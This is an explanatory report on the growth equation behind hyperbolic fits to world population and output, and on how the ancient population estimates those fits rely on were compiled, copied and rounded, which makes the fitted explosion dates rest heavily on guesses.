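# The reliability of ancient population and output estimates behind hyperbolic growth fits

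## What a hyperbolic growth fit is and what data it needs

Estimates of world population and world output go back thousands of years, and over that span the percentage growth rate has risen. A hyperbolic growth fit describes this history with a single curve, on which the percentage growth rate rises as population or output gets larger. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which some forecasters read as a clue to when growth might next speed up sharply. The early estimates are mostly educated guesses, so it matters how much the curve and its date depend on them.

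Exponential growth is the more familiar pattern. A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, which means that it takes the same time to double however large it has become. In hyperbolic growth, also known as superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises with size and each doubling takes less time than the last. Slate Star Codex's *1960* has a simple example: a world of 100 million people in 1 CE, whose first doubling takes a thousand years and whose every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Set beside a population that keeps doubling every thousand years, it looks like this, in millions of people:

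| Year | Doubling time stays at 1,000 years | Doubling time halves with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1500 | 283 | 400 |
| 1750 | 336 | 800 |
| 1875 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 2000 | 400 | infinite |

The right-hand column reaches infinity within 2,000 years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on never adds up to more than 2,000.

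Forecasters of advanced AI cite these curves because the usual explanation for them is a feedback loop, in which more people come up with more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the loop stopped around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose, and that AI systems able to do research could restart it.

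### The growth equation

The equation behind all such fits is short:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly growth responds to size. When B is 0, y^B equals 1 at every size, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic.

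Doubling y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. At B = 1 that factor is 2, so the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the right-hand column of the table. At B = 0.5 the factor is about 1.4, so growth still accelerates, but a population has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

To see where the infinity comes from, write the equation as a rate of change, dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

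y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side is a straight line that slopes down by the same amount every year, and a line that keeps sloping down reaches zero sooner or later. The left-hand side is 1/y^B, which can be zero only if y is infinite. This happens at the time t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB), the explosion date, and the whole curve takes the form

y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

The fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive B, though a smaller B makes that date later. Each doubling time is the previous one divided by 2^B, and terms that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the curve reaches infinity after 2,000 years when B is 1, after about 3,400 when B is 0.5, and after about 15,000 when B is 0.1.

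Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which applies similar equations to AI progress, notes that a hyperbola can follow the true path very closely until that path nears a ceiling, and then fit worse and worse.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, also gave a theoretical reason to expect B to be above zero. He derived B = 1 from two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. The second, from Malthus, is that population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level, so better technology produces more people rather than richer ones. Population growth then keeps pace with technological growth, so its percentage rate is also proportional to population.

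Kremer also worked through a variant in which each invention adds a fixed amount to the stock of technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so B is about 0.67. The theory therefore allows a range of positive values for B, all of which imply an explosion date, and the actual value has to be estimated from data.

### Who has fitted the curve

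Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, were the first to fit the hyperbolic curve, in *Doomsday* (1960). Many animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, but the researchers proposed that human populations might grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate. They found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s in reference works, and dropped any that looked like a copy of another. Their fit put B at almost exactly 1 and the explosion date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical estimate lay about 7% from the curve.

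A decimal of .87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's title names Friday the 13th. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The day has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

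Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the formula held until the 1990s. For 2000 it gives about 6.9 billion people, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and has since halved.

Kremer extended the population series back to 1 million BCE, where it starts with 125,000 people, and tested whether growth rates had risen with population. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used gross world product (GWP) instead of population. GWP is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Rather than a hyperbola, Hanson preferred a few exponential phases, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. In the revised version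 of 2000, a sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola went to infinity in 2004 and missed by 10%. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, since four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve and added chance to it. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds a random shock to growth at every moment, so an epidemic or a lucky invention can change the whole later course of history. The model gives a range of possible explosion dates, and the median is the one to quote. Roodman's preferred fit to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 has a B of 0.55 and a median explosion date of 2047. The same model fitted to world population has nearly the same B but a median of 2175, a delay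 that Roodman attributes to the worldwide fall in fertility.

| Work | What it fits | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1 CE to 1950s | B about 1; explosion date 2026 |
| Kremer | Population | 1 million BCE to 1990 | Test of whether growth is proportional to population |
| Hanson | Output | 2 million BCE to 2000 | Exponential phases preferred; comparison hyperbola explodes in 2004 |
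| Roodman | Output | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | B = 0.55; median explosion date 2047 |
| Roodman | Population | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | B = 0.56; median explosion date 2175 |

Roodman lists five more fits of this type from between 1996 and 2016, which apparently came without standard errors.

### What the fit needs from the past

To estimate B, one has to know how fast the world economy grew when it was small and when it was large. Roodman's figures allow a rough estimate by hand. Between 5000 and 4000 BCE, output grew by about 0.035% a year, starting from $2 billion. Between 2010 and 2019, it grew by about 3.5% a year, starting from $54 trillion. The economy had become some 27,000 times larger and its growth rate 100 times higher. Since 27,000 to the power 0.45 is about 100, these two periods alone imply a B of 0.45, not far from the 0.55 that Roodman gets from the full series. The modern figures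 are reliable, but the ancient growth rate is calculated from output figures for 5000 and 4000 BCE that nobody measured.

Researchers calculate early output by multiplying estimates of population and income per person, rather than estimating it directly. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year to get $1.6 billion. The $400 is economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence income, the amount just enough to live on. It is in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and over time. Maddison also supplies average world incomes for 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700 CE. For the other years before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population.

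In Roodman's preferred series, 18 of the 24 output values before 1820 use an income figure that Roodman worked out from population. From 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE, estimated population grows about 150-fold while estimated income per person rises only from $400 to $658, so early output is roughly proportional to early population.

Hanson's series has the same dependence, but indirectly. It builds on the work of the economic historian Brad De Long, who took his population figures from Kremer. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), Equitable Growth's reprint of De Long's 1998 paper, explains that he inferred early incomes from the growth rate of population. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on one historical atlas for most of the years between 10,000 BCE and the modern era, so any agreement among them about ancient growth does not count as three independent findings.

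Roodman's preferred series has 36 output figures between 10,000 BCE and 2019. The fit models each figure given the one before it, so the first serves only as a starting point and 35 observations remain. Only eight figures are from before the Common Era, and the earliest two are 5,000 years apart. The series gives the same output, $88 billion, for 200, 400 and 500 CE because the population estimate is 190 million in all three years.

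A graph can make these points look more impressive than they are. Graphs of hyperbolic growth usually put size on a logarithmic scale and space the years by the logarithm of the time left before the explosion date, which turns the curve into a straight line. Roodman's data lie close to such a line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions appearing as small deviations. But with 2047 as the explosion date, the years before 1000 CE take up about two fifths of the graph's width, so a good part of the apparent straight line rests on guesses.

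### Two questions to keep apart

Bad early data could do two kinds of damage, and it is easy to run them together.

Errors in ancient population estimates could shift the explosion date even if the equation is right and the world really has followed a hyperbola. One test of the fit's stability is whether the date would move by three years or by a century if the true population in 5000 BCE was half or double the estimate. Von Foerster and colleagues made a related claim. They asserted, without printing the calculation, that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the date's precision came from the later data.

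Bad data could also undermine the case for using the equation at all. Growth was slow for most of history and has been fast for the last two centuries. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that this could be the result of continuous acceleration or of a fundamentally new growth mode that took over. Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects a single constant growth rate for the whole period, but it does not rule out Hanson's sequence of exponential phases, which has no single growth rate either. If growth was hyperbolic, its rate should have risen gradually over the thousands of years of the farming era as population grew, whereas under separate phases it should have stayed roughly level until something new replaced farming as the main source of growth. Only evidence about those millennia can distinguish the two accounts, and for most of that time these fits rely on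 a handful of population guesses.

If the last few decades of data largely determine the date at which a fitted hyperbola goes to infinity, then the ancient figures could be badly wrong and hardly change that date. A steady date would therefore not be evidence that the ancient figures are right, or that a hyperbola is the right curve to fit to them.

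## How the long-run world population series were compiled

A world population total is the sum of figures for countries or regions, and for most of history most regions had no count. Rome and China counted their subjects for taxes and armies, but as late as the early 1860s only about two dozen sovereign countries had taken a census. *How many people on earth?* (Federico and Tena-Junguito, 2023) rebuilt the world total country by country from official statistics and the work of historical demographers. Federico and Tena-Junguito could not find enough sources to begin before 1800, and they call most of their figures for the first half of the nineteenth century highly conjectural.

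In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry compared six population series that reach back thousands of years and found "educated guess-work" behind all of them. At best, this means adding up regional estimates by people who know the regions, and at worst, picking numbers to suit a story about the past.

The guesses that matter most for hyperbolic fits come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on. Its figures for the period before farming come from population densities, and those for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a short account of how fast the world's population grew. The atlas has a curve for each country only after 400 BCE.

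### Before farming: density times area

To estimate how many people lived before farming, compilers multiply the area they think people inhabited by an assumed population density. The ecologist Edward Deevey published the best-known such series in *Scientific American* in 1960. It gives 125,000 people for 1 million BCE, 1 million for 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million for 25,000 BCE. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre and rounded the result. Deevey also assumed that the inhabited area kept growing over the whole period, so the growth in the series is partly an assumption.

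McEvedy and Jones started by using ape populations to estimate the number of *Australopithecus*, the small-brained ancestor of two or three million years ago. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre, and there were about 70,000 of them. Chimpanzees live more densely and over a wider range, so they probably number well over a million. McEvedy and Jones used the gorilla total as the lower limit for *Australopithecus* and the chimpanzee total as the upper limit.

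For *Homo erectus*, the first species they count as human, they measured the Old World south of 50 degrees north, excluding Australia, at 68 million square kilometres. They assumed that a quarter of this area was habitable and that the habitable part held one person per 10 square kilometres, which gives 1.7 million people. They set this density at a tenth of the gorilla's because early humans ate a good deal of meat. Animals turn only a few per cent of what they eat into flesh, so a given area supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters.

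Newberry cites the gorilla comparison as an example of a highly questionable leap. It is a little better than it sounds, because McEvedy and Jones also checked their density figure against modern hunter-gatherers, especially Aboriginal Australians. But nobody counted Aboriginal Australians before European settlement, and one continent is a weak basis for a world total.

The same multiplication can give very different answers, as three attempts show:

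| Estimate | Area (million km²) | People per km² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deevey, 300,000 BCE | 85 | 0.012 | 1.0 million |
| McEvedy and Jones, *Homo erectus* | 17 | 0.1 | 1.7 million |
| Kenneth Weiss (1984), 1 million to 500,000 BCE | 34.5 | 0.28 | 9.65 million |

Weiss's paper gives a population of 0.5 million, which Hanson preferred to Deevey's older figures. Roodman noticed that multiplying the paper's own area and density gives nearly twenty times as much. When asked, Weiss readily said that the paper probably contained an error.

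McEvedy and Jones estimated the population at the end of the Ice Age by applying the density they had used for *Homo erectus* to a larger territory. People had spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which about doubled the land available to them, and the climate had improved. They concluded that the population had somewhat more than doubled since 100,000 BCE and was approaching 4 million by 10,000 BCE. Roodman's preferred series begins with this figure of 4 million.

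Kremer's series begins earlier and joins the two sources, using Deevey up to 25,000 BCE and the atlas from 10,000 BCE. Population in the series rises from 3.34 million to 4 million over the intervening 15,000 years, or by about 0.0012% a year. That growth rate is the gap between two separate guesses, made with different assumptions about density. If Deevey's figure were 10% lower, the growth rate would be almost 60% higher.

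### From 10,000 to 400 BCE: a single paragraph

The country graphs in the atlas all start at 400 BCE. For the 9,600 years before that, the atlas gives a few figures for continents and a short account of the world as a whole.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to their origin. As far as Garfinkel could tell, they all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book. It is probably a paragraph in the atlas's global overview, which describes growth one millennium at a time. Its wording matches the atlas's totals, as the U.S. Census Bureau lists them, almost step for step:

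| Year | World population (millions) | Growth since the previous date, according to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | Sluggish |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | Nearly 50% |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | Roughly 100% |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | Roughly 100% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | Roughly 100% |
| 500 BCE | 100 | Doubling time falls from 1,000 years to 500 |

McEvedy and Jones introduce the growth rates in a paragraph without references, using the words "according to us", and say that the details are disputable but the overall picture is not. They were probably right about the overall picture, since farming feeds more people per square kilometre than hunting does, but a hyperbolic fit depends on the details.

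The chapters on the continents give some support. In Europe, according to the atlas, hunters never numbered more than 100,000 during the Ice Age and reached about 250,000 after it. Farming took the population past a million in the fifth millennium BCE, and it grew to over 2 million by 3000 BCE, 5 million by 2000 BCE and 10 million by 1000 BCE. These figures rest on another assumption about density, that hunters rarely reached 0.1 people per square kilometre while early farmers ordinarily lived at about 1. The tenfold difference is plausible, but it does not show how quickly farmers filled the land.

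McEvedy and Jones divided history into three cycles, each with a burst of population growth followed by a pause, and did not think that the totals followed a single accelerating curve. In their account, growth in the first cycle was fastest in the first millennium BCE, then slowed and stopped around 200 CE. A medieval cycle peaked at 360 million people in 1200, and a modern one began in the fifteenth century.

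### After 400 BCE: a curve for every country

The atlas gives a population curve from 400 BCE onward for each country or small group of countries, using 1975 borders. The continental and world totals are sums of these curves. For most countries, the early part of the curve has no data behind it, so the series is less solid than its detail suggests. For Burma, the compilers give population figures back to 400 BCE, but the sources they cite are one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. For the Maghreb, they give figures for two thousand years, although they remark that there is really nothing to base a calculation on before the nineteenth century.

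The long-run population series list references for each country but seldom explain how the estimates were derived from them. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out the methods from scattered remarks and from patterns in the figures.

Compilers often started from a country's first census and worked backwards. This works well with good records. Historians of England began with the 1841 census and worked back to 1541 using births and deaths from parish registers, plus rougher estimates of migration. Few countries have such records, and the population changes in the atlas are suspiciously even. England gains 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century, and Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

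Where a country had no records, McEvedy and Jones based their estimate on a neighbour's. In their series, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. More than a third of all countries have the same percentage growth between 1 and 1000 CE. McEvedy and Jones argued that population doubled between 1000 and 1300 in most European countries that have evidence, so it very likely doubled in the others too. This inference is reasonable for Poland and Hungary, but the practice means that forty country curves may contain far fewer than forty independent estimates.

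The compilers also estimated population from the economy, by asking what kind of farming a place had and how many people that farming could feed. According to Guinnane, they seem to have wanted the curves to show steady growth until the late Middle Ages.

Finally, they rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, between 10 and 20 million to the nearest 500,000, and between 20 and 100 million to the nearest million. Above 100 million they rounded to the nearest 5 million, and above a billion to the nearest 25 million. They left out words such as "around" and "maybe" because they found them tedious to read, so guesses and census counts look the same in the text.

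Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and the book claims only modest accuracy. Its introduction says that after trying every rough approach, one usually has an answer that is "fairly certain within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. That may be enough to tell whether Roman Italy had one million people or fifty million, but it is a poor basis for calculating a growth rate.

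### The choice of 170 million for 1 CE

The atlas gives a world population of 170 million for 1 CE, far below the estimates in five earlier sources, which ranged from 256 million to at least 300 million.

McEvedy and Jones gave two reasons for putting world population in 1 CE 100 million below the usual estimate. First, they had studied the Roman world and thought the case against higher figures there had become very strong. Second, most authorities had about 300 million people in both 1 CE and 1000 CE, which means no growth for a thousand years. They wrote that the lower figure fits better on the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees describes human population. They added that Deevey seemed to have read an even lower figure, 133 million, off his own graph in much the same way.

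The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants to use the figure to test a growth curve. A lower total for 1 CE makes growth before that date slower and growth after it faster. With 50 million people in 1000 BCE and 265 million in 1000 CE, as in the atlas, it works out like this:

| World population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 1000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1000 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.12% | 0.04% |
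| 300 million | 0.18% | −0.01% |

Growth slows in both cases, but much less with the atlas's figure, so the atlas's history looks more like the gradual acceleration of a hyperbola. The compilers chose that figure partly because it suited a rising curve, so a fit that shows a rising curve partly reproduces their assumption. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, call this "a dangerous circularity". The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben had similarly complained in 1979 that most authors get around the uncertainty about ancient periods by assuming more or less regular exponential growth.

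The Roman argument concerns the Mediterranean, but most of the world's population lived elsewhere. In the atlas, the whole Roman Empire had about 46 million people at its height in 200 CE. The argument may still be right, and a low figure for 1 CE could be correct.

### The other series

The economist Colin Clark's 1967 book on population and land use gives world totals from 14 CE onward. The demographer John Durand later graded Clark's regional figures from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had no data for that place and time and had assumed a growth rate. Apart from the figures for China, no figure for a date before 1750 got better than a C.

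Durand's own contribution was to judge other people's estimates. His *Historical Estimates of World Population* (1974), a report that became a journal article in 1977, gave ranges instead of single figures. He called them "indifference ranges" because he saw no reason to prefer one figure to another within them. The ranges therefore describe the state of the argument and have no particular probability of containing the true population.

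Biraben's series runs from 400 BCE to 1970. He explained that he had neither the means nor the time to go through the existing documents, so he collected the published figures for each country, considered what was known of its economic, political and medical history, and "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". Despite the complaint about regular growth, his method was similar to the atlas's, though he let the curves fall as well as rise. His world total drops from 255 million in 1 CE to 206 million in 400 CE.

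The United Nations gave a range of 200 to 400 million for 1 CE in a 1973 report, and a single figure of 300 million in *The World at Six Billion* in 1999. The 1999 table cites earlier UN publications as its sources, but Newberry found no estimates in them for years before 1950 and could not discover where the older figures came from.

The U.S. Census Bureau has collected these and other series in a single table, including one from a 1975 book by Ralph Thomlinson. The main estimates, in millions of people, are:

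| Series | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1000 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deevey (1960) | – | 133 | – | – |
| Clark (1967) | – | – | 280 | 427 |
| United Nations (1973) | – | 200–400 | – | – |
| Durand | – | 270–330 | 275–345 | 440–540 |
| Thomlinson (1975) | 1–10 | 200 | – | – |
| McEvedy and Jones | 4 | 170 | 265 | 425 |
| Biraben (1979) | – | 255 | 254 | 460 |
| United Nations (1999) | – | 300 | 310 | 500 |

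This report takes Deevey's and Clark's figures from the atlas. A comparison table in the atlas's appendix lists its own estimates as 270 million for the year 1000 and 415 million for 1500, slightly different from the figures it gives elsewhere.

The later columns agree fairly well on population size but much less on growth, which is what a hyperbolic fit uses. Between 1 and 1000 CE, world population grows by 56% in the atlas, by 3% in the UN's later table and not at all in Biraben's.

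### Who copied whom

Most series that forecasters use today are combinations of the ones above:

| Series | Where its early population figures come from |
|---|---|
| Kremer (1993) | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones to 1900, UN figures from 1920 |
| De Long (1998) | Kremer |
| Maddison (2001) | Largely McEvedy and Jones before 1500, with revisions |
| Livi-Bacci (1992) | Biraben |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, Livi-Bacci and others |
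| Roodman | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then mostly McEvedy and Jones |

Maddison preferred the atlas to its rivals because it was the most detailed and best documented, but he replaced its figures where newer research was available. By Guinnane's count, he changed 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, and kept the atlas's figures for the rest. His larger changes included doubling the population estimate for Peru in 1000 and raising Mexico's by half. For Asia in 1 CE, he tended to use higher estimates from other sources.

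HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, supplies population and land-use figures to climate researchers. Version 3.2, from 2017, goes back to 10,000 BCE. The notes to the previous version list the atlas, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci among the main sources. HYDE therefore draws on the atlas twice, directly and through Maddison, and on Biraben through Livi-Bacci. The notes also mention figures for provinces and states from Populstat, an online collection. Federico and Tena-Junguito complain that HYDE's compilers do not explain how they turned these sources into their series.

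Newberry still ranks HYDE as the best available series from 5000 BCE to the present, but only slightly ahead of the atlas, and mainly because HYDE's modern figures are better. For the ancient period, the choice between them matters less than their publication dates suggest. McEvedy and Jones relied on older work, especially a 1948 study by the historian J. C. Russell, so a recent database can contain guesses from the first half of the twentieth century.

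### Why the totals agree

Roodman observes that where published series overlap, they rarely differ by more than 30%. In the comparison table, this holds for 1000 and 1500, excluding the upper ends of Durand's ranges. The spread is wider for 1 CE, where the UN's later figure is 76% above the atlas's, and for 10,000 BCE, where Thomlinson's range runs from 1 million to 10 million.

The agreement over the last thousand years would justify some confidence in the figures, as McEvedy and Jones thought it did, if the compilers had worked independently. Suppose ten people each estimate a population with a typical error of 50%, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the ten will typically be off by only about 16%, because the errors partly cancel. If nine of them instead copy the tenth, all ten estimates will agree perfectly, but their average will be as wrong as the original.

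Compilers of the long-run world population series largely copied earlier estimates. Caldwell and Schindlmayr trace the modern consensus to the American statistician Walter Willcox, whose totals began in 1650. Willcox listed 68 earlier estimates, chose the figure that seemed most plausible for each continent and added them up. He particularly wanted to show that population had grown in the seventeenth century, as evidence that European expansion had affected the whole world, and this probably made him too ready to accept poorly supported numbers. Alexander Carr-Saunders and Durand supported his figures with some modifications, and the United Nations endorsed them. Later compilers extended the series back two thousand years or more without changing the existing figures.

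Compilers also had a reason to stay close to one another's estimates. A compiler with no data for a region will naturally look at what others have estimated, and would have to defend a total far outside the usual range. Guinnane says the atlas agrees with earlier totals "largely by construction", and notes that several economists have nevertheless cited the U.S. Census Bureau's comparison as if it endorsed the atlas.

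World totals can also agree when the figures behind them do not. In 1696 Gregory King, an English herald and statistician, estimated the population of the four known continents at 600 million. The atlas has 612 million for 1700, only 2% more. The continents look like this, in millions:

| Continent | King, 1696 | McEvedy and Jones, for 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 118 |
| Asia | 340 | 420 |
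| Africa | 95 | 61 |
| Americas | 65 | 13 |
| Total | 600 | 612 |

King estimated five times as many people in the Americas and over 50% more in Africa, but his lower figure for Asia happened to offset these differences. He also added 100 million for an undiscovered southern continent.

More recent estimates of world population in 1800 range only from about 890 million to 990 million. But the series that Federico and Tena-Junguito compare disagree much more about Africa than about Europe. The highest growth rate for Africa in the nineteenth century is more than three times the lowest, while the highest for Europe is only 20% above the lowest. Caldwell and Schindlmayr also trust the consensus least on Africa. They have little hope that anyone will ever establish reliable figures for dates before the eighteenth century.

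### Points that add no information

HYDE has many more dates than the atlas, but its compilers fill the gaps between older estimates by interpolation, calculating the missing values from the ones on either side. Roodman found no sign that this added new information about how many people had lived, so he decided against using HYDE for curve fitting. The interpolated values are useful to climate modellers, who need a number for every place and period, but harmful in a study of population growth itself.

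The atlas gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE, which implies a single growth rate of about 0.0045% a year. If someone uses that rate to fill in a value for every decade, the series will contain 500 identical growth rates. Treating these as separate observations in a statistical fit will produce far more certainty than the two original guesses can support. It will also make population growth look implausibly smooth for five thousand years, which would distort a model like Roodman's that estimates the size of random shocks, among other things.

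Roodman therefore kept to the atlas's dates and took from HYDE only its estimates of how uncertain the figures are. But the atlas's early figures have a milder form of the same fault. Its totals for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, and the three growth rates between them all come from McEvedy and Jones's remark that population roughly doubled in each millennium, so a fit treats a single guess as three observations.

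## How far the population figures could be wrong

Most compilers of long-run series gave a single figure for each date and no margin of error. Durand gave ranges, and Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, gave margins for version 3.2 of HYDE. The two differ widely:

| Year | HYDE's margin | Durand's range, as a margin |
|---|---|---|
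| 10,000 BCE | ±95% | – |
| 1 CE | ±75% | ±10% |
| 850 | ±50% | – |
| 1000 | about ±46% | ±11% |
| 1500 | about ±31% | ±10% |
| 1700 | ±25% | – |
| 1750 | about ±18% | ±5% |
| 1800 | ±10% | – |
| 1900 | ±5% | ±2% |
| 2000 | ±1% | – |

HYDE's compilers chose margins for seven dates and drew straight lines between them, which gives the approximate values in the table.

### What the margins mean

HYDE's margins of error come partly from the spread of published estimates and partly from the compilers' judgement. For 1 CE, the published estimates they found ranged from 27% below their own figure of 232 million to 42% above it, so they regard a margin of ±75% as cautious. They think a population outside that margin is very unlikely, but they give no probability, so anyone who uses the margin in a statistical model has to choose one. The typical error is about 38% if the margin covers 95% of the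 possibilities, but 75% if it covers only two thirds of them.

A margin that extends equally far above and below the estimate also suits ancient populations badly. HYDE's band for 1 CE runs from 58 million to 406 million, so the true figure could be a quarter of the estimate but not double it. The lower limit is about what the Han census of 2 CE recorded in China alone. For 10,000 BCE, Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give a range from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million, although people already lived on six continents. Their second band is twice as wide, and its lower limit is negative before 850 CE.

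HYDE's uncertainty band may be too narrow for recent centuries. Its compilers infer that the uncertainty is small because published estimates for the last 300 years lie close together, but those estimates are not independent, since many compilers copied one another. Some published figures still fall outside the band. For 1700, Klein Goldewijk (2005) found estimates from 410 million, by the historian Fernand Braudel, to 679 million, while the band around HYDE's current figure of 592 million starts at 444 million. For 1800, the U.S. Census Bureau table runs from 813 million to 1,125 million, or 16% either side of the midpoint, compared with HYDE's margin of 10%.

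Durand's ranges are much narrower, and the most widely used series fall outside them. His range for 1 CE is 270 to 330 million, while the atlas gives 170 million and HYDE gives 232 million. His letter grades for Clark's regional figures show more clearly which figures are weak, since he graded only China's above a C for any date before 1750.

None of these margins shows how errors at different dates are related, which matters most for estimating growth. If the errors in HYDE's figures for 1 and 1000 CE were unrelated, world population could have fallen by more than half over the millennium or grown eightfold and still be within the bands. But the estimated growth could still be about right if the same mistake affects both figures.

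### Guinnane's case against the atlas

Guinnane's 2023 critique of the atlas in the *Journal of Economic History* was about its use in studies that treat each country as an observation. Some of his objections matter less for a world total, but others matter more because a hyperbolic fit depends on growth rates, which the atlas's compilers often seem to have chosen first.

He considers 1500 only a rough dividing line, but it is the earliest date with anything like reliable estimates for even most European countries. Before then the atlas is largely guesswork, which shows in how often populations grow by round amounts. Of the 82 countries with figures for both 1 and 1000 CE, 35% double exactly, and 63% grow by a multiple of 50%. Between 1000 and 1500 the share growing by a multiple of 50% is still 53%. Real populations would not grow by such round amounts so often. Suppose a compiler believes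 that a country had 2 million people in 1000 CE and, with no earlier evidence, assumes that the population had doubled since 1 CE. The atlas then lists 1 million for 1 CE, and anyone who calculates the growth rate gets 0.07% a year, which is just the compiler's assumption expressed as an annual rate.

The atlas is also out of date, since it cannot include anything that historians have learned since 1978. England shows how much this can matter even for a well-documented country. Guinnane compares the atlas with the reconstruction from parish registers, which came out in 1981:

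| Period | Annual growth, atlas | Annual growth, parish registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

In the atlas, England's population growth slows gently for 150 years, but according to the registers it was fast, then stopped, then resumed. England is too small to change the world total much. But if the estimates for other countries are also too smooth, the world series will be too, and a model such as Roodman's will make history look more predictable than it was.

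The most serious fault for a growth fit is circularity, which arises wherever the atlas's compilers inferred population from their view of the economy. For instance, they used farming conditions to justify giving Colombia two thirds of its region's population at every date until 1500. Maddison then preferred the atlas's figures for Africa to older ones because its compilers had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Neither he nor the compilers offered independent evidence about the African economy.

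An invented example shows what this does to a hyperbolic fit. Take a plain of 1 million square kilometres with no population records. A compiler believes that farming improved at an ever faster pace, and so assumes these densities:

| Year | Assumed people per km² | Population | Time since last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 1 | 1 million | – |
| 1000 BCE | 2 | 2 million | 2,000 years |
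| 1 CE | 4 | 4 million | 1,000 years |
| 500 CE | 8 | 8 million | 500 years |

The doubling time halves with each doubling, so the fitted scale exponent B is exactly 1. This apparently perfect fit only reflects the compiler's belief about farming. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that in economic studies, too, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" the compilers started with.

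This is a particular problem for Kremer's feedback loop between technology and population, because if compilers worked out population from technology, half of the loop is built into the data. Estimating population from farming can still be useful, since archaeologists who know which crops people grew and how much land they irrigated can put real limits on a population. Guinnane objects that the atlas's compilers did not claim any serious knowledge of the economies they were reasoning from.

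### Why the errors are not classical

Economists who use doubtful data often assume that the errors are classical, meaning random and unrelated to the true value. In a standard regression, classical error in the variable being explained makes the results less precise but does not bias them, while classical error in an explanatory variable biases its estimated effect toward zero.

The atlas's compilers rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so their errors tend to grow with population. Guinnane simulated this by adding random amounts back to the rounded figures, 1,000 times for each of several assumptions about what the rounding had removed. He found a statistically detectable link between the rounding error and the population in 72% to 94% of the trials, depending on the year and the assumption.

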